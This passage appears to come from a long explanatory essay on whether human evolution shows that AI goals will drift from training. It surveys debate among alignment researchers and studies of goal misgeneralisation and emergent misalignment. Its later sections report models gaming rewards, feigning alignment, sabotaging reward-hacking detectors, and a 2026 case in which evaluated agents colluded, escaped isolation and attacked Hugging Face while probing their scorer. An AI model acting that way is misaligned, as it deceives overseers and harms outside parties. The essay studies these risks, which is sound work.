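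AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and each step of it changes the weights of the model they will use. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from small models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it didn't need to use more computation on tuning than on the final run. Developers usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope says that reusing the old training would add little because each model uses so much more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would add only 11% to the computation used for the newest.

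Pope writes that a developer could repeat the human jump for the same reason only by creating an inner optimiser whose training objective doesn't mention human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has, and letting it run without supervision. He accepts that AI could also advance suddenly if AIs sped up AI research, which has become much less hypothetical since he wrote, or if they gathered their own training data. He expects either route to produce a smaller and less general jump than culture did, and one that developers can study in advance.

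### Replies to the cultural explanation

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like resource-intensive machinery for imitation. If this machinery already existed, it is odd that such a large gain was still available.

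Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and competed and eventually produced fire, language and trade. As an illustration, he imagines that repeating a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Ancestral humans might have been able to transmit far more than 128 bits and still have lacked the spell until somebody stumbled on it. Progress would then have come as a jump, and its timing couldn't have been predicted from growth in how much people could transmit.

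One reader answered that these other channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver inherits a dam without learning how to improve it, and imitation shows an animal what to do but not why it works. Pope could revise his claim to say that other species lose the chance to *improve* what they have learned over generations. Evidence from chimpanzees supports this version. Some in West Africa learn to crack nuts with stones, and archaeologists have found stones that chimpanzees used for this more than 4,000 years ago, but the technique has hardly developed. The same evidence supports Kulveit's point, because it shows that being able to pass on a skill isn't enough to start a takeoff.

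Byrnes thinks that open-ended progress has three ingredients: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. Pope's account, by contrast, mostly concerns how much information people transmit. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available AI models did not yet do all three to any significant degree, though he warned that this might change quickly. If he is right about the ingredients, an AI that gained the missing ones could advance rapidly even if developers had wasted no learning beforehand.

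Mowshowitz objects to Pope's three conditions. He argues that an inner optimiser needn't be deliberate to be dangerous, and he sees no reason why its advantage must be a factor of billions. He also thinks Pope's two exceptions closely resemble the cultural mechanism. AIs that do AI research are like people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that collect training data are like people creating lessons for their children. If AIs could do the work of human researchers at machine speed and in many copies, he expects progress that used to take decades to take years or months.

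The two also disagree about whether the sudden jump in human ability is evidence about AI. Soares's argument assumes that the jump would have been very unlikely unless some general feature of optimisation makes such jumps likely, in AI as well as in evolution. On that assumption, the jump is strong evidence that such a feature exists. Pope thinks culture made the jump almost certain whether or not such a feature exists, so it is no evidence at all. Mowshowitz replies that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, everyone would have taken this as a sign that AI would do the same, so the jump must count as some evidence.

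Suppose that somebody starts out giving G a 30% chance and thinks the jump certain if G is true. On Pope's assumption the chance stays at 30%. If the jump had only an even chance of happening without G, it rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

Kulveit's doubts matter because Pope can treat the jump as almost certain only if he is right about what caused it, and nobody understands the origins of human culture well enough to know whether he is. The human case is therefore some evidence that abilities can jump, but much weaker evidence than Soares's argument requires.

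### Whether abilities outrun goals

A sharp left turn also requires an AI's good behaviour to fall behind its abilities, and Pope's account of culture doesn't rule this out. Such a gap can open without a sudden jump. Birth rates in France fell over generations, and people had plenty of time to notice.

Yudkowsky expects abilities to outpace alignment because the world corrects mistaken beliefs. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will see her bridges fall down. But training doesn't correct an unintended goal as long as it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one. Byrnes adds that growing abilities change the situation the goal operates in. A capable AI would keep creating options its developers never thought of, just as humans do by inventing things.

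Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue that goals should extend further than abilities, because it is generally easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes but has no idea how to make. An AI that had learned people's preferences could apply them to things that neither it nor they could yet do, and ask when it was unsure. This is a good argument that an AI could understand those preferences, but it also depends on the AI caring about them in new circumstances, which the other side doubts.

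Pope cites recent engineering to support his optimism. He lists eight techniques for aligning AI and eleven advances in AI capability, and expects that no advance conflicts catastrophically with any technique, though he would like researchers to check. Mowshowitz thinks this is only slight evidence, because all the systems involved had similar abilities and people fear what will happen with much more capable ones.

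Supervision is a clearer difference between the two cases. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, and there is no process in evolution that corrects a child while it is learning to want the wrong things. AI developers can inspect a system while it learns, stop it and change the training. Byrnes agrees that this "really changes the mental image". But an AI that is useful because it works out things its supervisors don't know will be hard for them to check. The speed of progress also matters, because people can supervise an AI much better if they have a year to study each new ability than if they have a day.

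## How far AI training resembles natural selection

AI training and natural selection both keep whatever scores well, and neither starts from a plan of the finished mind. But five differences, including supervision, affect how closely the result matches the score.

| | Natural selection | AI training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | How far an animal's genes spread | A correction for every word or so at first, later often one score for a whole task |
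| What changes | A genome, which builds a brain indirectly | The network's own weights |
| Environment | Wherever the animals happen to live | Text and tasks that developers choose, followed by whatever users bring |
| Correction once conditions change | Goes on, over many generations | Usually stops at release, unless the developer retrains the system |
| Foresight and inspection | None | Partial |

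### Dense and sparse feedback

The first difference is the amount of feedback. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a pessimist called Doomimir cites human evolution as empirical evidence that AI alignment will fail. His opponent, Simplicia, who wanted evidence about AI, argues that natural selection gives very little feedback. It changes how common genes are but offers no other guidance on how to behave, so the drives it produces depend on accidents of the ancestral environment. She argues that AI developers can give as much feedback as they like, which leaves less room for odd drives that happen to produce the right behaviour.

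AI training provides far more feedback than natural selection does. A chatbot first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and after every token the training makes the true next one more likely. A page of 500 words supplies roughly 650 corrections, and developers use trillions of tokens. An animal's whole life supplies natural selection with little more than a count of surviving young. The extra feedback favours better alignment, provided the text shows the behaviour developers want.

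Doomimir objects that developers then put the model through reinforcement learning. Simplicia replies that this usually includes a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. Training of this kind looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ stands for the pretrained model's probabilities, KL measures how far the two sets differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the pretrained model gives a manipulative answer once in a million times and an honest one otherwise, and that human raters score the manipulative answer one point higher. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the manipulative answer appears about 2% of the time. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million and it appears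 99.8% of the time. The penalty protects against rare bad answers only if it's strong enough compared with the reward they can earn.

Simplicia also assumes that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and that a little reinforcement learning then steers it. She concedes that it would be more dangerous if the abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning. Her assumption has weakened since 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, without giving it worked examples of reasoning to copy. Its score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew much longer. ByteDance's DAPO method, published two months later, dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move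 far from it.

Training like this gives sparse feedback. An attempt at a programming task might run to 50,000 tokens and earn a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining would make 50,000 corrections on a text of that length. DeepSeek's method also resembles natural selection in scoring each attempt against others at the same problem:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a push of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all 16 fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing, much as selection can't spread a trait that no animal has. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same push, whether it helped or not. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking: a useless gene variant spreads because it sits next to a useful one. The pushes on useless steps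 tend to average out over many attempts, but the pushes on a step that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the test do not, because that step raises the score.

Recent training has moved partway back towards sparse feedback like evolution's, which is bad for alignment, but it still starts from a model trained on human-written text.

Doomimir also argues that training isn't precise enough. If a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, developers have to hit one target in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and he thinks that making a model's behaviour look more human gains them a few bits at most. Simplicia doubts that the target is so narrow. Pretraining supplies vastly more than 100 bits, so the amount of feedback can't be the obstacle. But the feedback also has to distinguish the intended goal from alternatives, and a million more mazes with red doors still wouldn't distinguish seeking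 doors from seeking red things.

### What the two processes adjust

The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. With only about one bit for every 17,000 connections, genes can't set each connection individually, whereas gradient descent sets every weight in a neural network.

*The evolution argument sucks* concludes that natural selection and AI training produce different things. Natural selection produces a type of body, and each individual then grows up and learns for itself, whereas a training run produces the AI that people will use. Some people do aim to have as many descendants as possible, so brains with that goal are possible even if no genome could reliably build them. At most, the analogy shows that developers couldn't give an AI the right values by choosing only its size and its learning rule, and nobody is trying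 to do it that way.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks gradient descent is blunter than natural selection and expects this to make alignment harder, according to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. In support of this view, a small genome has room only for fairly simple rules, which often carry over to new situations, while a network with a trillion weights can store many special cases. But Simplicia points out that networks seem to prefer simple solutions too, or they wouldn't cope with new inputs at all.

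On balance, adjusting the network directly favours better alignment, because developers can correct the behaviour of the system they'll release. But they can do this without knowing what program the updates are building inside the network. When Doomimir asks what that program is, Simplicia can only answer, uncomfortably, that people are working on it.

### Dogs, hens and beetles

Animal breeding lies between natural selection and AI training, since it works on genes but a person picks the goal. Simplicia thinks breeding basically works, and expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would stay roughly friendly even after becoming smarter than people.

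The best-documented case began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding from the farm foxes that tolerated people best. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him, reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups sought out human contact in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time she wrote. Some foxes also had floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for, though critics have since argued that these traits already existed on the fur farms the founding animals came from.

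Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce the total number laid. A breeder might choose the best layer from each shared cage, but a hen can become the best layer by attacking her cagemates. If her bullying lets her lay 10 more eggs but makes each of eight cagemates lay 5 fewer, the breeder will choose her even though the cage has lost 30 eggs. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, recalling a talk by the poultry geneticist William Muir, says that after six generations of such breeding, a cage that had held nine hens held three. He says the others had died in the fighting and the survivors had almost no feathers.

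In an experiment published in 1996, Muir selected whole cages of hens rather than individual birds. Each cage held daughters of the same father. Within a few generations, deaths fell from 68% a year to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens living alone. Yearly egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237. Hamilton's rule helps to explain why this worked, since a bully in such a cage mostly injures her own sisters.

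In an experiment described in 1976, Michael Wade kept many small populations of flour beetles and founded new ones every 37 days, in one treatment from the populations with the most adults and in another from those with the fewest. The two treatments diverged within three or four rounds. Wade traced the differences partly to fertility and speed of development, but also to cannibalism, because flour beetles eat eggs and young. The cannibalism would have surprised biologists who had supposed that selection for small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. Doomimir says that the beetles took to cannibalism *instead* of breeding less. This oversimplifies the result, because the treatments also differed in fertility.

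Simplicia accepts these cases but says they surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection favours. Muir's results support her, because the problem largely went away when he changed the score. Unlike human evolution, the hen and beetle cases also show how a score can leave out what the person who chose it wanted. If a company rewards its AI for reducing customer complaints, the AI might improve the service, or it might make the complaints form hard to find.

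These cases share a limit. The breeder could see that hens had died and had complete power over the survivors, and nobody knows how friendly a dog would be if it no longer needed its owner. A critic of the breeding comparison says it leaves out the most important change, from a creature with few options in fixed surroundings to one that can remake its surroundings.

### Many learners at once

Sotala hopes that developers can keep rewarding the same thing. This is harder when many AIs learn together, because what works for each AI depends on what the others have learned.

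Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2019 with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. First the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to climb over with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place. To the researchers' surprise, the seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders started locking the boxes too.

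The scoring rule never changed, as Sotala would point out, but the behaviour it reinforced changed several times, as it does among competing animals. A constant reward therefore doesn't make it easy to predict which habits a system will acquire. In this respect, training many agents together is about as hard to predict as natural selection. Training one model on a fixed collection of text is easier to predict, because the text doesn't adapt.

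### Surroundings, correction and inspection

Developers choose the environment in which an AI learns, and Simplicia says they can control this equivalent of the ancestral environment down to its finest details, for example by adding mazes with blue doors. This clearly favours better alignment. However, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI with enough power to ignore people, and nobody can safely create that situation as a test. Imitating it convincingly would also be difficult. If psychologists told a man that he was now emperor of the galaxy, he wouldn't believe them, and his behaviour would reveal little about how he would rule.

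AI training differs from natural selection in how it corrects for changed conditions, in ways that both hurt and help alignment. Natural selection is slow but never stops, whereas the weights of most AI models stay fixed once they are in use, which is worse for alignment. But a developer can act far more quickly than selection. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because users noticed the flattery and the model ran on the company's own computers. A developer can't recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

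Foresight and inspection should also help, since developers can think about future conditions and look for signs of trouble inside a network. But inspection can select for problems that escape it. For centuries, rice farmers in China weeded by hand, pulling up whatever didn't look like rice. Barnyard grass that resembled rice survived, and some of it is now very hard to tell from rice before it flowers. Developers who discard every model that fails a particular test may likewise select for models that pass it but still have the problem, so inspection works best when they use a failure to find and fix its cause.

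### Pope's three conditions

AI training has changed a lot since Pope gave his three conditions for repeating evolution's failure. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he suggests that developers who fear they have built a brain-like inner optimiser check whether any part of the system updates itself a billion times more often than the main training process does. In 2023 he knew of nothing close. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and other researchers then found that it worked about as well with almost no inner-loop computation.

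AI training partly meets Pope's condition that an objective omit human values, but the omission is in the outer objective, whereas Pope put it in the objective of a second learner inside the network. The brain's own training signals don't refer to genetic fitness. Similarly, much of the reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026 rewards a model for passing tests or reaching the right answer, without reference to human values. However, the model has already learned a great deal about human values from text, and developers usually also train it on helpfulness and honesty.

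Training doesn't meet the second condition, that the inner process does far more optimisation than the outer one, but long use of a model could. Long chains of reasoning fall far short, though some readers think they come close. A model might write 50,000 tokens in one attempt, but Pope credits a brain with 24,000 times as many updates in one generation. Writing a token also doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model works out disappears when the attempt ends unless something saves it. But AI agents can keep notes for later agents to read. If they do so for months while the weights stay fixed, everything the system learns comes from the inner process.

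Developers can supervise AI training, whereas nobody supervises natural selection. In practice, though, automatic graders score most attempts and people read only a small sample. Companies also let agents work for hours between checks. Supervision is therefore less close than in 2023, when people mostly read a chatbot's answers one at a time, but it is still far from absent.

Pope never claimed that his conditions covered AI systems that do AI research. One such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a form of natural selection. A language model proposes changes to computer programs, automatic tests score them, and the best go on to the next round. One of the resulting programs ran 23% faster than the code it replaced and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Engineers can read such a program before they use it, and it has no goals of its own.

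Pope worries more about AIs that choose or write the training data for later AIs, because he thinks a model's values come mainly from its data. In his view, changing the formula that adjusts the weights would hardly affect how nice a chatbot is. He considers the immediate effects of new data fairly predictable, since training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He is less sure about the effects of repeatedly training each model on the previous one's output.

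Using models to teach later models has become common, and this weakens another part of Pope's comparison. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) summarises Pope as saying that AI training is like "a single, continuous lifetime". But a series of models that each teach the next is more like human generations passing on a culture, and small errors in values could build up from one model to the next.

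So developers haven't fully met the three conditions. This is evidence that AI training won't fail for the same reasons evolution did, but it's weaker evidence that training will go well, because an AI could acquire bad goals in some other way.

### How much supervision an AI will get

Steven Byrnes, whose story of the goddess Ev described a designer who stayed away for 100,000 years, thinks much of the disagreement is about supervision. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* separates testing an AI before release from supervising it while it works. Byrnes favours testing but doubts that it can give much confidence. He has watched people all his life and can observe his own mind, yet he has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that ran a company would likewise have to keep learning things that no test could anticipate.

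Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism. The first is that people will take part in every step, so they can give feedback on each new option as it arises. He agrees that this described how people used AI when he wrote, in January 2025, but expects it to end when AIs can make open-ended discoveries on their own. He also thinks plans to have AI solve the alignment problem are circular. Tools that make researchers 50% more productive may be safe enough, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the kind of AI that the research is meant to make safe.

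The second is that an AI working alone will keep its good motives and apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task. Byrnes is undecided, and worries that it might also find inventive ways to satisfy its own drives, as people did when they made video games. Even if it didn't, he thinks obedience might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a leak, and an AI that followed their wishes would help with that research. To talk them out of it, an AI would need a source of good judgement other than their wishes.

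The third is that developers will do better than Ev and build the right motive in directly. Byrnes leans towards pessimism here, because the motive would have to survive one new discovery after another, including discoveries the AI made about itself. He also mentions that developers could avoid the problem by giving AIs social and moral drives that people approve of and then accepting whatever the AIs come to want, roughly as people already do with their children.

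Byrnes accepts that the sharp left turn, as he understands it, wouldn't happen if AIs always had much the same abilities and ideas as their supervisors and the supervisors kept correcting them. He doubts that assumption, and it's certainly less safe now than when he wrote, because agents do much longer pieces of work alone. But developers and their customers partly choose how long agents work alone, whereas nobody made that choice for early humans.

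### Reviews of the 2025 book

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treated its evolution argument as central. The philosopher Will MacAskill called the comparison fine for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for showing that a system in new conditions may not do what its makers trained it to do, but bad as a guide to how hard alignment is. His most basic objection was that nothing was trying to make humans pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to make AI behave well in them. He also said that developers can look inside a model, shape it in detail and test it in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up.

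MacAskill's most distinctive point is that developers can select against a desire to multiply or gain power, while natural selection strongly rewards such desires. This is a real advantage, similar to breeding docile cattle from wild ones. But it is only partial, because money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any long task, and companies want AIs that are good at long tasks.

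A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had left out most of its argument. On this reading, evolution shows only that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. The alarming conclusion also depends on developers finding some of the complications hard to spot or repair, and on others appearing only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. The defender added that several of the differences MacAskill raised concern everything developers do, not a single training run. Another reader answered that the book never made this distinction and that hardly anyone would read it that way.

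The defender's reading strengthens the book's argument, but it also means accepting much of MacAskill's point. If the conclusion depends on faults being hard to find and repair, the evidence for it has to come from AI rather than evolution, because nobody was looking for faults in early humans.

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues more bluntly that the book barely justifies the step from people's taste for ice cream to the claim that AIs will end up badly misaligned however developers train them. Transformer's *Book Review* asks why humans keep monkeys around if more powerful beings tend to eliminate weaker ones. The example isn't very reassuring, because about 60% of primate species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people clear their forests for other uses.

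A reviewer can reject the analogy and still be pessimistic about the future, or even accept the conclusion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an exchange under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he expects people to spoil the future even if alignment goes well. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Byrnes agrees with about 90% of the book. He disputes some steps in its argument but thinks there are more than enough other reasons to accept its conclusion.

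*The evolution argument sucks* goes further than MacAskill and argues for dropping the comparison altogether. The average death toll of past wars is a reasonable starting point for guessing how deadly the next war will be, but once a war is under way, it would be absurd to rely on that average when there are reports from the front. Similarly, evolution may have been a sensible starting point in 2005, when nobody had built anything like today's AI systems. A reader replied that the underlying claim never depended on evolution. The claim is that a good score in training doesn't show how a system achieved it or what the system will do in new conditions. Evolution was only one example, and researchers can now test the claim on AI systems themselves.

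## What trained AI systems show

Sotala distinguished the weak version of the argument from the strong one in the comments under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He added that there wasn't yet much data on how far a trained system's behaviour would drift in new conditions. Researchers have been collecting such data since 2021, first from small agents in simple video games and later from large language models.

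### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play games in which a program generated new levels, so that no agent could succeed by memorising a level. They then changed one feature of each game and watched what the agents did.

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
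|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin could be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese, always in the upper right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials |
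| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which used up a key; chests outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

These agents earned little reward in new conditions but still acted as if they were pursuing some goal, and Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only for such cases. To define this precisely, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of a set of possible goals with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed routine. In a simple grid world, an agent that walked to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. They acknowledge that nobody could do this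 calculation for a large system.

Counting only coins makes the CoinRun result look milder than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. The agent then got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. But a coin is often on the agent's path anyway, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

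Small changes to training made a large difference in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. Moving the cheese around within a small region of the upper right corner helped somewhat, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

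The weak version of the evolutionary argument predicted these results well. Langosco and colleagues liken their agents to people who care about food or love more than about the number of their descendants. They add that goal misgeneralisation can occur without an inner optimiser, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. An agent that runs to the right needn't be planning anything, so the problem is more general than the human case suggests. The failure doesn't support the strong version, because a few well-chosen training levels can largely remove it, although it is hard to know which levels to choose before anything has gone wrong.

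### What reinforcement predicts

Pope would explain these results without evolution. His general rule, from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that reinforcing an action makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. By that rule, the CoinRun agent, like the mouse, was repeating what training had reinforced, since it had moved right and then been rewarded thousands of times.

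Somebody who had watched the training and knew Pope's rule could probably have guessed what would happen in CoinRun, the maze with cheese and the game with keys. The rule helps predict which proxy may replace the intended goal, whereas the analogy with evolution implies only that some proxy may do so.

The yellow gem is harder for him to explain. Training had reinforced moving towards a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Neither the rule nor the analogy with evolution predicts which the agent would choose. It usually chose the gem, presumably because of something about the network or the way it learns.

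In a further test on CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, leaving the spot the critic rated most highly. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same rewards, but watching the agent in training could not have revealed this, because the wall always stopped it in ordinary levels.

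Pope also gives an example from language models in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. If predicting text were its goal, a model that could influence its future training data should choose text that is very easy to predict. When a prompt tells a model that it has this influence, the model instead chooses text that suits the role the prompt gives it. Pope concludes that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal.

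This is evidence against the fear that a trained system will pursue its training score at any cost. But it is also an example of a system not pursuing what it was trained for, which can happen according to the evolutionary argument. Pope and Yudkowsky agree that this can happen, but disagree about whether the resulting behaviour is predictable.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model has learned from human writing that actions can be alike in many ways, such as being dishonest or being kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how much these similarities can matter. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

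The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions on other topics. About a fifth of its answers were harmful, such as giving dangerous advice or recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users in the examples had requested for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect.

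*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested other kinds of bad advice. Researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

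Research in 2026 has confirmed the effect in newer models and shown that it varies between them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered Betley's eight questions 30 times before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on secure code and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Alignment fell after the insecure code in all four families. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no misalignment in one mid-sized Alibaba model after the same kind of training. The 2026 paper also reports new experiments on models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, each fine-tuned twice from different random starting points to see whether the effect recurred. It attributes much of the misalignment to training for too long. If that is right, stopping earlier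 would be a simple remedy.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before Betley's paper came out did not predict its result. This fits the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the link between training and the resulting goals is complicated. But the human case wouldn't have led anyone to expect this particular result. People's taste for ice cream, for instance, doesn't suggest that someone who picks up bad eating habits will also start lying to friends.

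Pope's rule explains the results better, though mostly in hindsight. If we count hiding a flaw from a user as a kind of deception, a model trained to do it should become more deceptive elsewhere, while behavior that has little to do with deception should change less. The GPT-4o replication in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows roughly this pattern. After fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general test of alignment.

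In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could partly predict from these recordings how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, which is more specific than anything the evolutionary analogy offers. They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions, which helps to explain why the misalignment spreads.

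Emergent misalignment supports the weak version, because a system's behaviour in new situations was quite unlike what its training examples seemed to teach. It fits the strong version less well, because these models talk like villains from human fiction, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to want things that look pointless and alien. The models are also fairly easy to repair. In the OpenAI study, training on a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour, at least on the tests the researchers used.

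### Cheating that spread

Betley's team chose the bad examples themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether something similar could arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. The danger there is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model some information about reward hacking. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible, and as expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its results on tests of other misbehaviour got sharply worse. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended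 to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three changes to the training did help: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third change, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

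The researchers rewarded the same cheating in both cases, but the results were very different depending on what the model had been told about it. Reward sets the size of each update, but the instruction affected what the model learned from it. Natural selection has no equivalent of that instruction, so learning within a human life is a better comparison. Someone who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become a less honest friend, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing. A person who gets used to cheating in exams, though, might well start cheating at work.

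This means that "similar circumstances" in Pope's rule has to include what the learner takes its behaviour to mean. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to apply in advance, because developers would have to know how a model interprets each task. The study also doesn't show how often reward hacking spreads in practice, since the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them.

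Such repairs may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) looked again at models trained on insecure code, this time mixed with good data. These models seemed aligned in the standard tests, but their misalignment came back when the conversation looked like programming. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have thought that the good data had solved the problem.

This result fits Pope and Turner's belief that learned influences on behaviour depend on context. It also supports the worry that a system that behaves well in the situations developers test may not do so in others. The result is evidence for the weak version of the evolutionary argument, though the size of the drift depends heavily on the situation.

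### Agents at OpenAI in 2026

The experiments so far used models that researchers had deliberately trained badly. In July 2026, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

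If that is right, these agents focused heavily on how they were being scored, whereas hardly anyone cares how many copies of their genes there will be. The analogy with evolution would lead us to expect an AI that pursues something that merely correlated with a high score in the past. The incident is closer to Lawrence Chan's expectation that varied training would favour systems that pursue reward directly. Pope's rule could also explain it, since agents that have often earned reward by working out what a test requires will probably keep doing so.

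The agents' motive is uncertain, however. Knowing how a scorer works is useful for almost any goal that depends on passing the evaluation, including finishing the task. METR had to infer the agents' goals from their behaviour and their written reasoning, which may leave out some of the causes of that behaviour.

Cannell's argument about aligned populations relied on private passions cancelling out, but more than half of these agents joined the same attack. Because there were so many similar agents and they could talk to one another, their faults added up.

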